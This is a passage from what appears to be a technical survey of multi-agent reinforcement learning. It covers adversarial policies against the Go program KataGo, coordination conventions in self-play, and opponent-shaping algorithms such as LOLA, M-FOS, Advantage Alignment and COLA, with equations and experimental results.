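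Yet human amateurs beat the adversary, even though the adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals. Some researchers had expected such rock-paper-scissors relationships to fade among highly skilled players of real games. People can also copy the adversary's strategy. One of the study's researchers, a Go expert, used it without computer help to win over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot, and even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

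### What happened when the defender retrained

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions where the ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network at 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary for another 1,155 GPU-days, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

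*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. In one of the other two, a defender and an adversary trained in turn for nine rounds, and the defender played 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest adversary. In the other, a vision transformer replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board through small local patches. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network might learn a local rule for judging whether stones are safe, and that this rule might fail on large rings.

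| Defender | Adversary's compute, as a share of the defender's | Defender's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **KataGo, June 2022 (no defence)** | 10% | 4,096 | 97% |
| **KataGo, May 2023 (ring positions)** | 13% | 4,096 | 47% |
| **KataGo, May 2024 (more ring positions)** | 9% | 4,096 | 75% |
| **KataGo, May 2024 (more ring positions)** | 9% | 65,536 | 56% |
| **Nine rounds, last adversary in the series** | 26% | 65,536 | 42% |
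| **Nine rounds, newly trained adversary** | 5% | 512 | 81% |
| **Vision transformer** | 467% | 65,536 | 78% |

The last adversary needed more compute than its defender only because the transformer had trained for 563 GPU-days, compared with more than 20,000 for the KataGo networks. The transformer also lost 2.5% of games to the original adversary, which had never trained against it. So convolutional networks are not the sole cause of the weakness, although architecture may affect how severe it is. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that a network combining convolutional and transformer layers reduced the success rate of the existing ring attack from 70% to 24% on a small set of games. The other defences failed against adversaries trained against them, and this test did not include such an adversary.

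After nine rounds, the defender beat every earlier adversary in the series, so its weakness was not simply a matter of forgetting. But the new adversaries changed the size of the ring or the stones inside it, and the defender's training did not carry over. These changes are minor to a person, and even an amateur can defend by capturing the small group inside the ring. The defence did make attacks require more compute. The new adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096. The defence also seems to have weakened ordinary play somewhat, because the original KataGo won 66% of games against the defender when both used 4,096 visits.

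Another adversary, which did not rely on rings, beat KataGo's December 2023 network in 91% of games at 512 visits by getting it to give away two stones for no benefit. This attack worked less well against deeper search.

No later test appears to have shown that a Go program can withstand newly trained adversaries. 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), a Chinese news report from August, quotes the Go champion Ke Jie as saying that people can now beat the best programs by deliberately playing badly, even with a nine-stone handicap. This was an informal remark on a livestream, but it is consistent with the earlier experiments.

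### Why self-play left the gap

KataGo gradually improves one network using games in which that network plays both sides. It never computes an exact best response to the average of its past policies, so the convergence guarantee for fictitious play does not apply to it.

If that judgement is wrong about rings, the opponent doesn't try to capture them and the owner doesn't protect them, so few games reveal the mistake. Gradual improvement is also unlikely to lead to the ring attack, because an agent that uses it loses to almost everyone except KataGo. The adversary found it because it was trained only to beat KataGo.

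Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, since the same weakness appears in several Go programs and persists with a different network. They have not shown this directly, and they also mention deep learning in general as a possible cause. They suggest policy-space response oracles or other methods designed to approach an equilibrium. However, the nine-round defence already resembled a small population method, since each adversary was an approximate best response. Its failure suggests that a population method would need many more kinds of attack, or a network that generalises better from each one.

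### Drones that learned to avoid only each other

Racing isn't zero-sum, because a collision can put both drones out of the race. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained small drones in simulation for three-lap races through seven gates. A learning drone raced against past versions of itself 75% of the time and against policies from a fixed league of 20 the rest of the time. Four of the league's policies had trained alone and ignored other drones, and the other 16 came from groups that had trained together.

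For comparison, four drones learned at the same time with independent PPO. They almost never collided because they had settled on complementary routes. When the researchers raced copies of just one of these policies, the drones completed only about 60% of the race on average before crashing. A route learned to avoid three particular drones is little help when the other drones follow the same route. The StarCraft results for independent PPO could not show this problem because those agents played with the teammates they had trained with.

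League-trained drones completed about 90% of the race in the same four-drone test. That test favours league training because the drones race copies of themselves, and the league trains them against their own past versions. League training again had the highest completion rate in a fairer test of 64,000 simulated races with mixed groups. Its drones averaged 4.96 seconds a lap, compared with 4.93 for drones trained alone. The drones trained alone won the most races but failed to finish most of the time, so the best training method depends on whether only first place counts. The mixed groups came from the same kinds of training that supplied the league, so although the individual opponents were new, most were of a kind the league-trained drones had already raced.

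The league-trained policy then flew real drones against Marvin Schaepper, a five-time Swiss champion, without having trained with people. In five one-on-one races, the drone completed every race, while Schaepper completed 53% of the distance on average. In four races with three drones and Schaepper, the figures were 92% for the drones and 58% for Schaepper. But Schaepper was usually behind and took risks to catch up, so these races are weaker evidence of how the drones would handle a person who gets ahead and blocks them. Only one pilot took part, and a motion-capture system gave the drones everyone's position.

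### How self-play creates private conventions

In a zero-sum game, self-play keeps exposing an agent to new strategies because each side gains by finding the other's weaknesses. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho et al., 2025) explains that exploration in a cooperative game can instead stop at the first good solution, because neither agent gains by changing its strategy alone.

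In one example game, a red agent and a blue agent start on opposite sides of a grid and earn a reward while they stand on different goal squares, one up and one down. "Red goes up, blue goes down" works perfectly, and so does the reverse. If separately trained pairs settle on each convention half the time, a red agent from one pair and a blue agent from another will be compatible only half the time. With ten independent choices of this kind, only one in 1,024 pairs of strangers would agree on all of them, although every agent would score perfectly with its own training partner.

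Researchers have tried to prevent such conventions by varying the partners, the environments or both:

| Method | Training partner | Training layouts |
|---|---|---|
| **Self-play** | Itself | One |
| **Fictitious co-play** | A frozen population | One |
| **Cross-environment cooperation (CEC)** | Itself | Many |
| **Cross-environment co-play (CECP)** | A frozen population | Many |

Fictitious co-play trains an agent with partners taken from different self-play runs and different stages of training. The agent can then learn to go up if its partner goes down, and down if its partner goes up. But it has only seen one layout, and in the experiments it failed when the goals or starting positions moved.

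CEC instead moves the goals and starting positions in every episode. A fixed rule such as "red goes up" no longer works, so agents need a rule that fits many layouts, such as taking the nearer goal. Separately trained agents are more likely to share such a rule. CEC agents scored 0.931 with unfamiliar partners on the original layout, which they had never seen, while an ideal partner that responds perfectly to either convention would score 0.955. CEC also beat self-play and fictitious co-play, although both had trained on that layout.

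The 2025 study then used Overcooked, a cooking game in which two players prepare and deliver meals together. A program generated solvable kitchens from up to $1.16\times10^{17}$ possibilities, and every method trained for 3 billion steps. With human partners, CEC scored higher than population-based training, and people preferred it to all the other methods.

### When varied environments are not enough

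*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task where CEC still produced private conventions. The task has two goals, and two agents earn a reward only if they both reach the same one and stay there. CEC agents coped well with new goal positions, but their scores fell when they met new partners. With both new partners and new positions, they scored about half as much as CECP agents. This may be because the agents must still choose between two goals wherever the goals are placed, and each training run can settle that choice differently.

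CECP first trains several self-play agents across many layouts. It then freezes early, middle and late versions of six of them and trains a new agent with these partners, again across many layouts. The new agent also learns to predict the next state of the game, which requires it to anticipate its partner's move. This prediction seems to matter, because removing it lowered CECP's scores, and Jha and colleagues had already tried combining varied partners and environments without good results.

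In Overcooked, CECP had the highest average cross-play score on five standard kitchens, even though it had not trained on them and the single-layout methods had trained on each one separately. It also beat CEC on 100 other new kitchens, where the single-layout methods failed. In another test, 73 people each played one short game with agents from each of six methods. CECP earned the highest average score, and people rated it the most adaptable.

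These results favour combining the two kinds of variety, but the comparison with CEC does not use equal compute. At 3 billion steps per agent, training six partners and the final agent takes 21 billion steps, seven times as many as training one CEC agent. The unfamiliar AI partners in the cross-play tests were trained by the same method as the agents, with different random seeds, so the human test is better evidence that the agents can work with strangers.

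### Testing against players that do not adapt

A held-out set consists of players that an agent never met in training. If they are a random sample of the players it will meet later, the agent's average score with the held-out players estimates how well it will do with the later ones. But playing more games with the same players does not make the sample more varied. For example, the original Go adversary lost all 50 games against the retrained KataGo, so its true win rate was probably below 6%, but those games did not show how well KataGo would do against a new adversary.

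Testing against held-out opponents gives only a lower bound on exploitability, and averaging the results can hide weaknesses that some of those opponents expose. In matching pennies, suppose half the held-out opponents always show heads and half always show tails. A learner that always shows heads and one that mixes heads and tails evenly both average 0. But an opponent that learned during the test would soon win every round against the first learner and only break even against the second.

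If held-out players don't learn from one game to the next, testing against them cannot show how the agent's behaviour would change theirs over repeated games, even if they react within a game, as tit-for-tat does. People do learn, so an agent may score well with human partners partly because they adapted to it, although one short game gives them little time to do so.

The Go experiments trained the attacker against a frozen defender. This is realistic for a program that is never updated after release, but it may underestimate a defender that keeps learning. In the nine-round experiment, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. Tseng and colleagues therefore suggest defenders that update while adversaries are still looking for an exploit. The result would then depend on how quickly each side learns from the other, which can't be measured when either side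 is frozen.

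## How do opponent-aware learners predict and shape others' learning?

An opponent-aware learner predicts how a co-player will update its policy, whereas most of the learners described so far treat their co-players as fixed, average over their past behaviour, or correct for changes after they happen. It can then prepare for the predicted update, or it can practise opponent shaping, which means choosing its own behaviour partly to influence that update. Despite the name, researchers mostly study opponent shaping in games that are not zero-sum, where it can lead self-interested learners to cooperate but also lets one learner exploit another.

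### From a naive learner to LOLA

Suppose two agents have policy parameters $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ and losses $L_1$ and $L_2$, where each agent's loss is its negative expected return. Let $\nabla_1$ and $\nabla_2$ be derivatives with respect to $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$. If agent 1 is a naive learner, it treats $\theta_2$ as fixed and updates $\theta_1$ in the direction $-\nabla_1L_1$.

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, proposed a method (LOLA) that evaluates the loss after the co-player's next update. It assumes that the co-player is naive and has step size $\alpha$, so that

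$$\Delta\theta_2=-\alpha\nabla_2L_2(\theta_1,\theta_2)$$

The agent then minimises $L_1(\theta_1,\theta_2+\Delta\theta_2)$, which for a small step is approximately $L_1+\Delta\theta_2\,\nabla_2L_1$. With one parameter each, differentiating with respect to $\theta_1$ gives

$$\underbrace{\nabla_1L_1}_{\text{naive gradient}}+\underbrace{(\nabla_1\nabla_2L_1)\,\Delta\theta_2}_{\text{anticipation}}+\underbrace{(\nabla_1\Delta\theta_2)\,\nabla_2L_1}_{\text{shaping}}$$

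The anticipation term adjusts the naive gradient to account for the co-player's next learning step, $\Delta\theta_2$. The shaping term arises because that step depends on $\theta_1$. It multiplies the agent's influence on the step by the step's effect on the agent's own loss. Foerster and colleagues' original rule leaves out the anticipation term.

LookAhead, which Zhang and Lesser proposed in 2010, keeps the anticipation term and drops the shaping term. It treats $\Delta\theta_2$ as a constant, so the agent accounts for the co-player's step without trying to change it.

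In matching pennies, where $L_1=-xy$ and $L_2=xy$, the opponent's predicted step is $-\alpha x$, and the learner changes $x$ in proportion to $y-\alpha x-\alpha x$. The first $-\alpha x$ comes from anticipation, which makes a learner that favours heads favour them less because the opponent is about to move towards tails. The second comes from shaping, which lowers the learner's preference for heads further because that preference drives the opponent towards tails. When both players use steps of 0.1 for 100 rounds, plain gradient play increases the distance from equilibrium to 1.64 times its starting value. LookAhead, which includes only the anticipation term, reduces it to 0.61 times the starting value, and including both terms reduces it to 0.22.

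Both methods use the co-player's payoff function, so they are not uncoupled, and Hart and Mas-Colell's impossibility theorem does not apply to them. Shaping only adds more damping in matching pennies, but it can change which equilibrium the learners reach in other games.

### The iterated prisoner's dilemma

The standard test is the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the repeated game from the tit-for-tat example. Foerster and colleagues used these payoffs per round, with the row player's first:

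| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, whatever the other player does. In a single round, the only equilibrium is for both to defect. The repeated game has many equilibria, including mutual defection and mutual tit-for-tat. Each learner's policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

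Shaping is easier to see with a simpler policy, in which the learner cooperates with probability $p$ if the co-player has just cooperated and $q$ if it has just defected. Each time the co-player cooperates instead of defecting, it loses 1 now and gains $2(p-q)$ on average in the next round. With a discount factor of 0.96, the co-player gets a higher return by cooperating if $p-q$ is above about 0.52.

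If the co-player currently ignores the learner's moves, the naive gradient lowers both $p$ and $q$, because cooperating reduces the learner's payoff by 1 and brings nothing in return. The shaping term adds the effect on the co-player's next update. A larger gap between $p$ and $q$ moves the co-player towards cooperation, so the term raises $p$ and lowers $q$. Tit-for-tat has the largest possible gap, with $p=1$ and $q=0$.

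In Foerster and colleagues' experiments, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round, almost the payoff of constant defection. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06 and played tit-for-tat 81% of the time. When the learners had to estimate their gradients from sampled games, naive pairs again averaged −1.98 and LOLA pairs averaged −1.17. In a separate set of runs that paired a LOLA learner with a naive one, the LOLA learner earned −1.28 and the naive learner earned −1.54, both better than the result for naive pairs.

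The method also worked, less reliably, with neural networks in the Coin Game, where a red agent and a blue agent collect red and blue coins on a grid. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Naive learners picked up coins regardless of colour. LOLA learners that could read each other's parameters picked up coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. This fell to about 60% when they had to model the other agent from its actions.

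In *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, Letcher, Foerster and colleagues (2018) isolated the effect of the shaping term by comparing LOLA with LookAhead, which predicts the co-player's next step but lacks that term. LookAhead learners mostly defected in the prisoner's dilemma, while LOLA learners mostly played tit-for-tat, so prediction alone was not enough to produce cooperation.

### When shaping moves the equilibrium

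LOLA can push agents away from an equilibrium they have already reached. Letcher and colleagues show this with two riders facing opposite directions on a tandem, who pedal with forces $x$ and $y$. Their losses are $(x+y)^2-2x$ and $(x+y)^2-2y$, so they should balance their forces, but each prefers to pedal forwards. At every equilibrium, $x+y=1$ and the losses average 0.

At such a point the naive gradients are zero, but the shaping term is not. Each rider predicts that if it pushes a little harder, the other will ease off, which would help it. Both therefore push harder, and neither eases off. With $\alpha=0.1$, they settle at $x+y=4/3$, where their average loss is 4/9.

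Letcher and colleagues' remedy, stable opponent shaping, multiplies the shaping term by a number between 0 and 1. The algorithm reduces this number if shaping would turn the update against LookAhead's direction. It also shrinks the number towards 0 as the players' naive gradients vanish, so that shaping doesn't push them away from an equilibrium. In the tandem game the average loss returned to 0, and in the prisoner's dilemma the results were almost identical to LOLA's.

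They also proved that for small enough steps, LookAhead and stable opponent shaping converge from nearby starting points to any stable fixed point that meets a regularity condition. Here "stable" means that the naive gradients are zero and continuous gradient play would not amplify a small deviation. The theorem doesn't cover the equilibrium of Jordan's three-player game, because gradient play spirals away from it. It also applies to bad equilibria as well as good ones.

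### Planning over many updates

LOLA usually looks only one update ahead, and it has to differentiate through the co-player's learning rule. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) removes both restrictions with M-FOS, which treats the whole learning process as a meta-game where each step is an episode of the original game. The state consists of all agents' current policies, the action is the agent's own next policy, and the reward is its return in that episode.

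The co-player's learning rule is now part of the meta-game's transition law. As with tit-for-tat, the problem is stationary if the rule is fixed and the state contains everything the rule uses. The agent can then use any standard reinforcement learning method, such as PPO, and can accept lower returns in early episodes to influence many of the co-player's later updates. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) simplifies M-FOS into SHAPER, which uses a single policy with memory that persists across episodes.

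M-FOS usually learns to exploit naive learners when trained against them, while two M-FOS agents trained to shape each other learn to reciprocate, according to *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024). In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this exploitation in a tournament where mutual cooperation earned each player 3 per round. M-FOS averaged 3.88 against a naive learner, which averaged 1.08.

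Training such agents from samples is difficult because a co-player normally learns from a batch of $B$ games at once. An action changes the rewards in its own game straight away, but through the co-player's update it later changes the rewards in all $B$ games. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, derived the correct credit for an action in game $b$:

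$$\frac1B\Big(R_b^{\text{now}}+\sum_{b'=1}^{B}R_{b'}^{\text{later}}\Big)$$

Here $R_b^{\text{now}}$ is the agent's remaining reward in that game's current episode, and $R_{b'}^{\text{later}}$ is its reward from all later episodes of game $b'$. The algorithm, COALA-PG, multiplies this credit by the gradient of the action's log-probability and sums the results over all actions and games.

Suppose $B=100$ and a defection gains the agent 1 now, but the co-player's response later lowers the agent's reward by 0.02 in each of the 100 games. The total effect is $1-2=-1$, and dividing by $B$ gives a credit of −0.01. An estimator that followed only the game with the defection would count $1-0.02=+0.98$ and reinforce the defection. Meulemans and colleagues report that M-FOS's estimator similarly gives too much weight to the current episode. Their own gradient estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on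 average, and requires no derivatives through the co-player's learning.

### How extortion can turn into cooperation

Meulemans and colleagues explain why agents that try to manipulate each other would end up cooperating. Their explanation starts with how a shaper learns to extort a naive learner.

A shaper with $p=0.6$ and $q=0$ cooperates 60% of the time after its co-player cooperates and always defects after its co-player defects. With the payoffs in the table above, a co-player that always cooperates earns −1.8 per round on average, slightly more than the −2 it would get from mutual defection, while the shaper earns −0.6. A naive learner facing this policy does best by cooperating, although the shaper gets most of the gain over mutual defection.

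If two such extortioners meet, they eventually stop cooperating and both end up with −2. But each now faces a player that rewards cooperation, so with a discount factor of 0.96, each act of cooperation is worth $-1+2\times0.96\times0.6\approx0.15$. Both can gain by cooperating more, including by returning the other's cooperation more than 60% of the time.

In experiments with exact gradients, learning-aware agents learned to extort naive learners even if they started by always defecting. When two of these extortioners trained against each other, they learned to cooperate. Agents also learned to cooperate in a group that mixed naive and learning-aware agents, but a group with only learning-aware agents stayed at mutual defection. Without naive learners, no co-player changed quickly enough within a training run for the agents to discover the benefits of shaping.

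The account also explains why Meulemans and colleagues found that pairs of LOLA agents did badly when they looked many steps ahead. LOLA simulates a naive learner that starts with the co-player's current parameters. With few look-ahead steps, the simulated learner still behaves much like the actual co-player, so the update combines an incentive to extort with an incentive to respond well to another extortioner. With many steps, only the incentive to extort remains. Meulemans and colleagues also found that a policy from a pair looking 20 steps ahead extorted a new naive learner, and that adding the naive gradient back improved the pairs' results.

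The evidence is weaker when agents learn from samples. Meulemans and colleagues reported cooperation in mixed groups trained with COALA-PG. Lee and colleagues reproduced the exploitation of naive learners but could not reproduce the cooperation. COALA-PG has no released code, so Lee and colleagues had to reconstruct it, and their reconstruction may explain the failure.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, found the same progression without separate naive learners. Their sequence-model agents played half their games against each other and half against fixed policies with random action probabilities. To do well, an agent had to work out its co-player's policy during a 100-round game and adapt to it. This quick adaptation made it vulnerable to extortion, like a naive learner, and training between extortioners again led to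 cooperation. Agents defected if they knew from the start whom they faced, or if they trained only against another learner. Language models also adapt within a conversation, so they might be open to similar shaping.

The two studies share some authors and rely mainly on the prisoner's dilemma, although Meulemans and colleagues also found more cooperative behaviour in a game where players share the work of cleaning a river.

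### Advantage Alignment

Differentiating through a co-player's update is expensive with large networks, and planning over many updates takes a lot of experience. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, replaced both with a change to the ordinary policy gradient. If $A_t^i$ is agent $i$'s advantage, as in PPO, from the joint action at time $t$, the modified advantage is

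$$A_t^{*,i}=A_t^i+\beta\gamma\sum_{j\neq i}\Big(\sum_{k<t}\gamma^{t-k}A_k^i\Big)A_t^j$$

The sum in brackets measures how well recent play has gone for agent $i$, with older events discounted by $\gamma$. $A_t^j$ measures how good the current action is for co-player $j$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of shaping. The formula favours actions that help the co-player when recent play has gone well for agent $i$, and actions that hurt the co-player when it has gone badly.

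Suppose that $\beta=0.2$, $\gamma=0.9$, and an action has an advantage of −0.1 for agent $i$ and +1 for the co-player. If agent $i$'s only previous advantage was +2, one step ago, it is discounted to 1.8 and the modified advantage is $-0.1+0.2\times0.9\times1.8=0.224$, so training makes the action more likely. If the previous advantage was −2, the modified advantage is −0.424, and training makes the action less likely.

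The formula assumes that co-players tend to choose actions with higher long-term value for themselves. Rewarding a co-player after it does something helpful raises the value of that behaviour to the co-player. Duque and colleagues proved that earlier shaping methods align advantages implicitly. Their own method, which aligns advantages explicitly, also works with continuous actions and more than two agents.

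### The investment game

In *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping*, Duque, Ciuca and colleagues (2026) tested Advantage Alignment in InvestESG, a simulation of five companies and three investors over 100 years. Each year, companies decide how much capital to spend on reducing climate risk, and investors decide which companies to fund. Heatwaves, heavy rain and droughts destroy capital, and each company's spending on reducing climate risk makes these events less likely for everyone.

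With the simulation's default settings, even extreme incentives for investors to favour climate spending barely changed the outcome, so the researchers made this spending 70 times as effective. They proved that a simplified version of the game becomes a social dilemma at some level of effectiveness, where spending helps the group but not the company that pays.

Under the new setting, Advantage Alignment without any climate incentives produced more total wealth than independent PPO with or without incentives. It achieved the same final climate risk with less spending and distributed capital more evenly across companies. PPO agents trained to maximise the sum of everyone's rewards failed to find the best outcome once there were more than two companies and two investors, while Advantage Alignment still found the same solution with up to ten agents.

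However, even without incentives, PPO agents spent more on reducing climate risk than Advantage Alignment agents did, but at the wrong times and without coordinating, so selfishness does not seem to have been their main problem. The training methods also differed in whether agents shared network parameters. Under Advantage Alignment, all companies shared one set and all investors another, while the PPO agents had separate parameters because sharing made them perform worse.

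Duque, Ciuca and colleagues also identify a bias that may help explain the results. Early in training, the value estimates lag behind the improving policies, so past advantages look positive on average. The formula then adds a positive multiple of the other agents' advantages to each agent's own, much as if they were maximising a shared reward. The study therefore shows that the algorithm can train a coordinated group, but not that one company could use it to influence others that learn independently.

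### What a shaper needs to know

The methods differ in how much they need to know about a co-player:

| Method | Information about the co-player |
|---|---|
| **LOLA, LookAhead, stable opponent shaping** | Parameters or a fitted model of its policy, payoffs, learning rule and step size |
| **M-FOS** | Current policy in small matrix games; rewards in the Coin Game |
| **SHAPER, COALA-PG** | Only what the agent observes during play |
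| **Advantage Alignment** | Rewards or other data for estimating its advantages |

*COLA* (2022) points out that a LOLA learner's prediction is wrong for any co-player that is not naive, including another LOLA learner. M-FOS, SHAPER and COALA-PG don't need a formula for their co-players' learning rule, but they need co-players that learn during training. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) tries to influence co-players' beliefs instead of their policy parameters, though its results in games with hidden roles were sensitive to the critic's quality.

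Lee and colleagues trained against simulated co-players to discover DUOS, an update rule that later needs only the agent's own payoffs and its record of play. After 50 matches of the prisoner's dilemma, a naive learner facing a DUOS agent cooperated in 92.9% of rounds, while the DUOS agent cooperated in 16.4%. When the DUOS agent instead played its final policy from the first match onward, without updating it, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1%. The naive learner had therefore learned to cooperate because of how the DUOS agent's policy changed, not just because of the policy it ended with. In the Coin Game, though, the discovered rule was almost the same as an ordinary policy gradient and did not shape the other agent's learning.

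Lee and colleagues also reproduced earlier results for LOLA and for M-FOS against naive learners, but their reconstruction of Advantage Alignment failed to reproduce its prisoner's dilemma result in all six training runs.

Shapers trained only on naive learners can do very badly against each other. In the game of Chicken, two players drive towards each other, and each earns 3 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. M-FOS and SHAPER both learned to drive straight because naive learners give way. When Lee and colleagues matched them against each other, M-FOS averaged 0.06 per round and SHAPER 0.26.

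## Does opponent awareness restore stationarity or move the problem up a level?

A LOLA learner mispredicts another LOLA learner because it models its co-player as a naive learner. It could model its co-player as a LOLA learner instead, but then its own update rule would no longer be LOLA, and two learners using this new rule would mispredict each other.

### Higher-order LOLA

*COLA* asks what happens if learners keep making this improvement. Call naive learning order 0. A learner of order $n+1$ assumes that its co-player is of order $n$, and follows the gradient of the loss it expects after the co-player's step:

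$$h_1^{n+1}=-\alpha\nabla_1L_1(\theta_1,\theta_2+h_2^n),\qquad h_2^{n+1}=-\alpha\nabla_2L_2(\theta_1+h_1^n,\theta_2)$$

Order 1 is LOLA without the linear approximation that gave its three-term formula. The look-ahead rate $\alpha$ is the step size each learner assumes the other uses, and here it is also the step size both actually use.

If the updates converge as the order increases, then under mild conditions the limit satisfies both equations with the same $h_1$ and $h_2$ on each side. Such a pair of updates is consistent because each learner responds correctly to the update the other actually makes.

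The tandem game shows when the updates settle. The riders' losses are $(x+y)^2-2x$ and $(x+y)^2-2y$, and every point with $x+y=1$ is an equilibrium. Let $s=x+y$, and suppose a rider expects the other to change its force by $as+b$. The rider's expected loss is then $((1+a)s+b)^2-2x$, and a gradient step on this loss has the same form, with

$$a_{\text{next}}=-2\alpha(1+a)^2,\qquad b_{\text{next}}=2\alpha\,[1-(1+a)b]$$

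Starting from $a=b=0$, the first pass gives the naive update $-2\alpha s+2\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.1$, the slopes $a$ for orders 0 to 3 are −0.2, −0.128, −0.152 and −0.144, and they approach −0.146. Near this limit, each extra order multiplies the remaining error by about $1-\sqrt{1+8\alpha}$, which shrinks the error only if $\alpha$ is below 3/8.

At $\alpha=0.5$, the slope alternates between −1 and 0 forever. A rider who expects no reaction cancels any extra force, but does nothing if they expect the other rider to cancel it, so each extra order of reasoning reverses the previous conclusion. The recursion is equivalent to the logistic map, a standard example of chaos, and for many values of $\alpha$ above about 0.7 the slopes never settle into a repeating pattern.

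At $\alpha=1$, the slope stays at −2, but the constant $b$ grows from 2 to 6, 14 and 30, roughly doubling with each order. *COLA* measures such failures with a consistency loss, which is the squared difference between the two sides of the equations, summed over both riders and averaged over sampled positions.

| Look-ahead rate | LOLA | Sixth-order LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **1.0** | 128 | 131,072 |
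| **0.5** | 12.81 | 12.35 |
| **0.3** | 2.61 | 0.66 |
| **0.1** | 0.08 | 0.000002 |

The top row follows from the algebra. At $\alpha=1$, orders $n$ and $n+1$ differ by $2^{n+2}$, and twice the square of that difference is 128 for $n=1$ and 131,072 for $n=6$. Higher orders make the predictions much better at small look-ahead rates and much worse at large ones.

Consistent LOLA, the method that gives *COLA* its name, skips the sequence of orders by training neural networks to output updates that satisfy both equations. In the tandem game, its consistency loss was below $10^{-13}$ at every rate tested, including those where higher-order LOLA diverges.

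### Correct predictions can still spoil an equilibrium

In the Tandem game, LOLA pushes the two riders away from equilibrium. *COLA* shows that consistent updates, in which each rider correctly predicts the other's update, do so too. Earlier researchers were therefore wrong to suspect that LOLA does this because each rider mispredicts the other.

For the limit of higher-order LOLA in the tandem game, substituting $u=1+a$ turns the slope equation into $2\alpha u^2+u=1$. The riders stop moving at $s=x+y=1/u$, which at $\alpha=0.1$ is about 1.17 rather than the equilibrium value of 1. Their average loss there is exactly $2\alpha=0.2$, compared with 0 at equilibrium and about 0.41 under exact LOLA, so consistency removes about half of the excess loss.

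Once the riders stop adjusting their effort, each correctly expects the other to hold steady. Each also correctly expects that if it pedalled one unit less hard, the other's next update would make up 0.146 of the difference. That expected response makes easing off less attractive, so both keep pedalling too hard. *COLA* proves that at any look-ahead rate, no pair of consistent linear updates preserves more than one of the game's infinitely many equilibria.

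A related method, competitive gradient descent, helps to isolate the cause. Its inventors, Florian Schäfer and Anima Anandkumar, wrote in 2019 that it reproduces higher-order LOLA, but *COLA* shows that it actually reproduces higher-order LookAhead. Each rider predicts the other's step, taking into account that the other is predicting too, but treats that step as something it cannot influence. Each rider's update is

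$$-\frac{2\alpha(s-1)}{1+2\alpha}$$

which is zero at $s=1$, so every equilibrium survives. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, however, competitive gradient descent leads to mutual defection. The attempt to influence the co-player is therefore what moves the riders off their equilibria, and it is also what makes cooperation possible in the prisoner's dilemma.

Consistency does make shaping more stable. In matching pennies, consistent updates multiply the squared distance from equilibrium by

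$$\frac{1+\alpha^2}{(1+2\alpha^2)^2}$$

which is below 1 for any positive $\alpha$. At $\alpha=1$ it is 2/9, while LOLA with both the anticipation and shaping terms doubles the squared distance. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the methods tested in *COLA* defected at a look-ahead rate of 0.03. At a rate of 1, Consistent LOLA learned a noisy form of tit-for-tat with a nearly optimal total payoff, while higher-order LOLA diverged. The learned updates were only roughly consistent there, with a loss of 1.06, but fourth-order LOLA's loss was 381.

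Consistent updates also need not be unique. At $\alpha=1$, the tandem game has two consistent rules, $-\tfrac12(s-2)$ and $-2(s+1)$, where $s=x+y$. If $s=1$, a rider using the first rule increases its force by 0.5, and a rider using the second reduces its force by 4. Two riders who choose different solutions will therefore mispredict each other. *COLA* found that separate training runs of Consistent LOLA reached similar solutions in the games where it checked this. But the method still requires each learner to know the other's payoffs and parameters, and to assume that the other follows the matching rule.

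### When two learners treat each other's learning as the environment

M-FOS and COALA-PG treat each co-player's whole learning run as part of the environment. Meulemans and colleagues note that this reduces the task to an ordinary single-agent problem as long as the co-players' learning rules stay fixed.

To see what happens otherwise, let $z$ be the state of the meta-game, including everyone's current policies, and let $\psi$ describe how the co-player changes its policy over a run. The learner faces transition probabilities of the form

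$$P_{\psi}(z'|z,a)$$

where $a$ is what the learner does next. For a naive co-player with a fixed step size, $\psi$ never changes. But if the co-player is itself learning how to shape others, it revises $\psi$ after each run, partly in response to what the learner did. The learner then faces endogenous nonstationarity again, with learning rules in place of policies.

Groups made up only of learning-aware agents also lack co-players that change quickly enough during a run to reveal the benefits of shaping. Adding naive learners changes the incentives so much that constant defection by everyone is no longer an equilibrium. M-FOS used a similar remedy, training agents first with naive co-players and gradually moving them on to playing each other.

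Learning rules may change more slowly than policies, but this doesn't necessarily make nonstationarity a smaller problem at the higher level, because data also arrives more slowly there. If a naive co-player's policy shifts by 1% per game and a shaper's learning rule shifts by 1% per run, a learner at either level faces a 1% shift for each new data point.

Adding another level, where an agent learns how its co-players learn to shape others, would have the same weakness and require far more games. If a learning run takes 1,000 games and a shaper needs 1,000 runs, the shaper needs a million games. An agent that needed the training histories of 1,000 shapers would need a billion games.

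### Adapting within a game and between games

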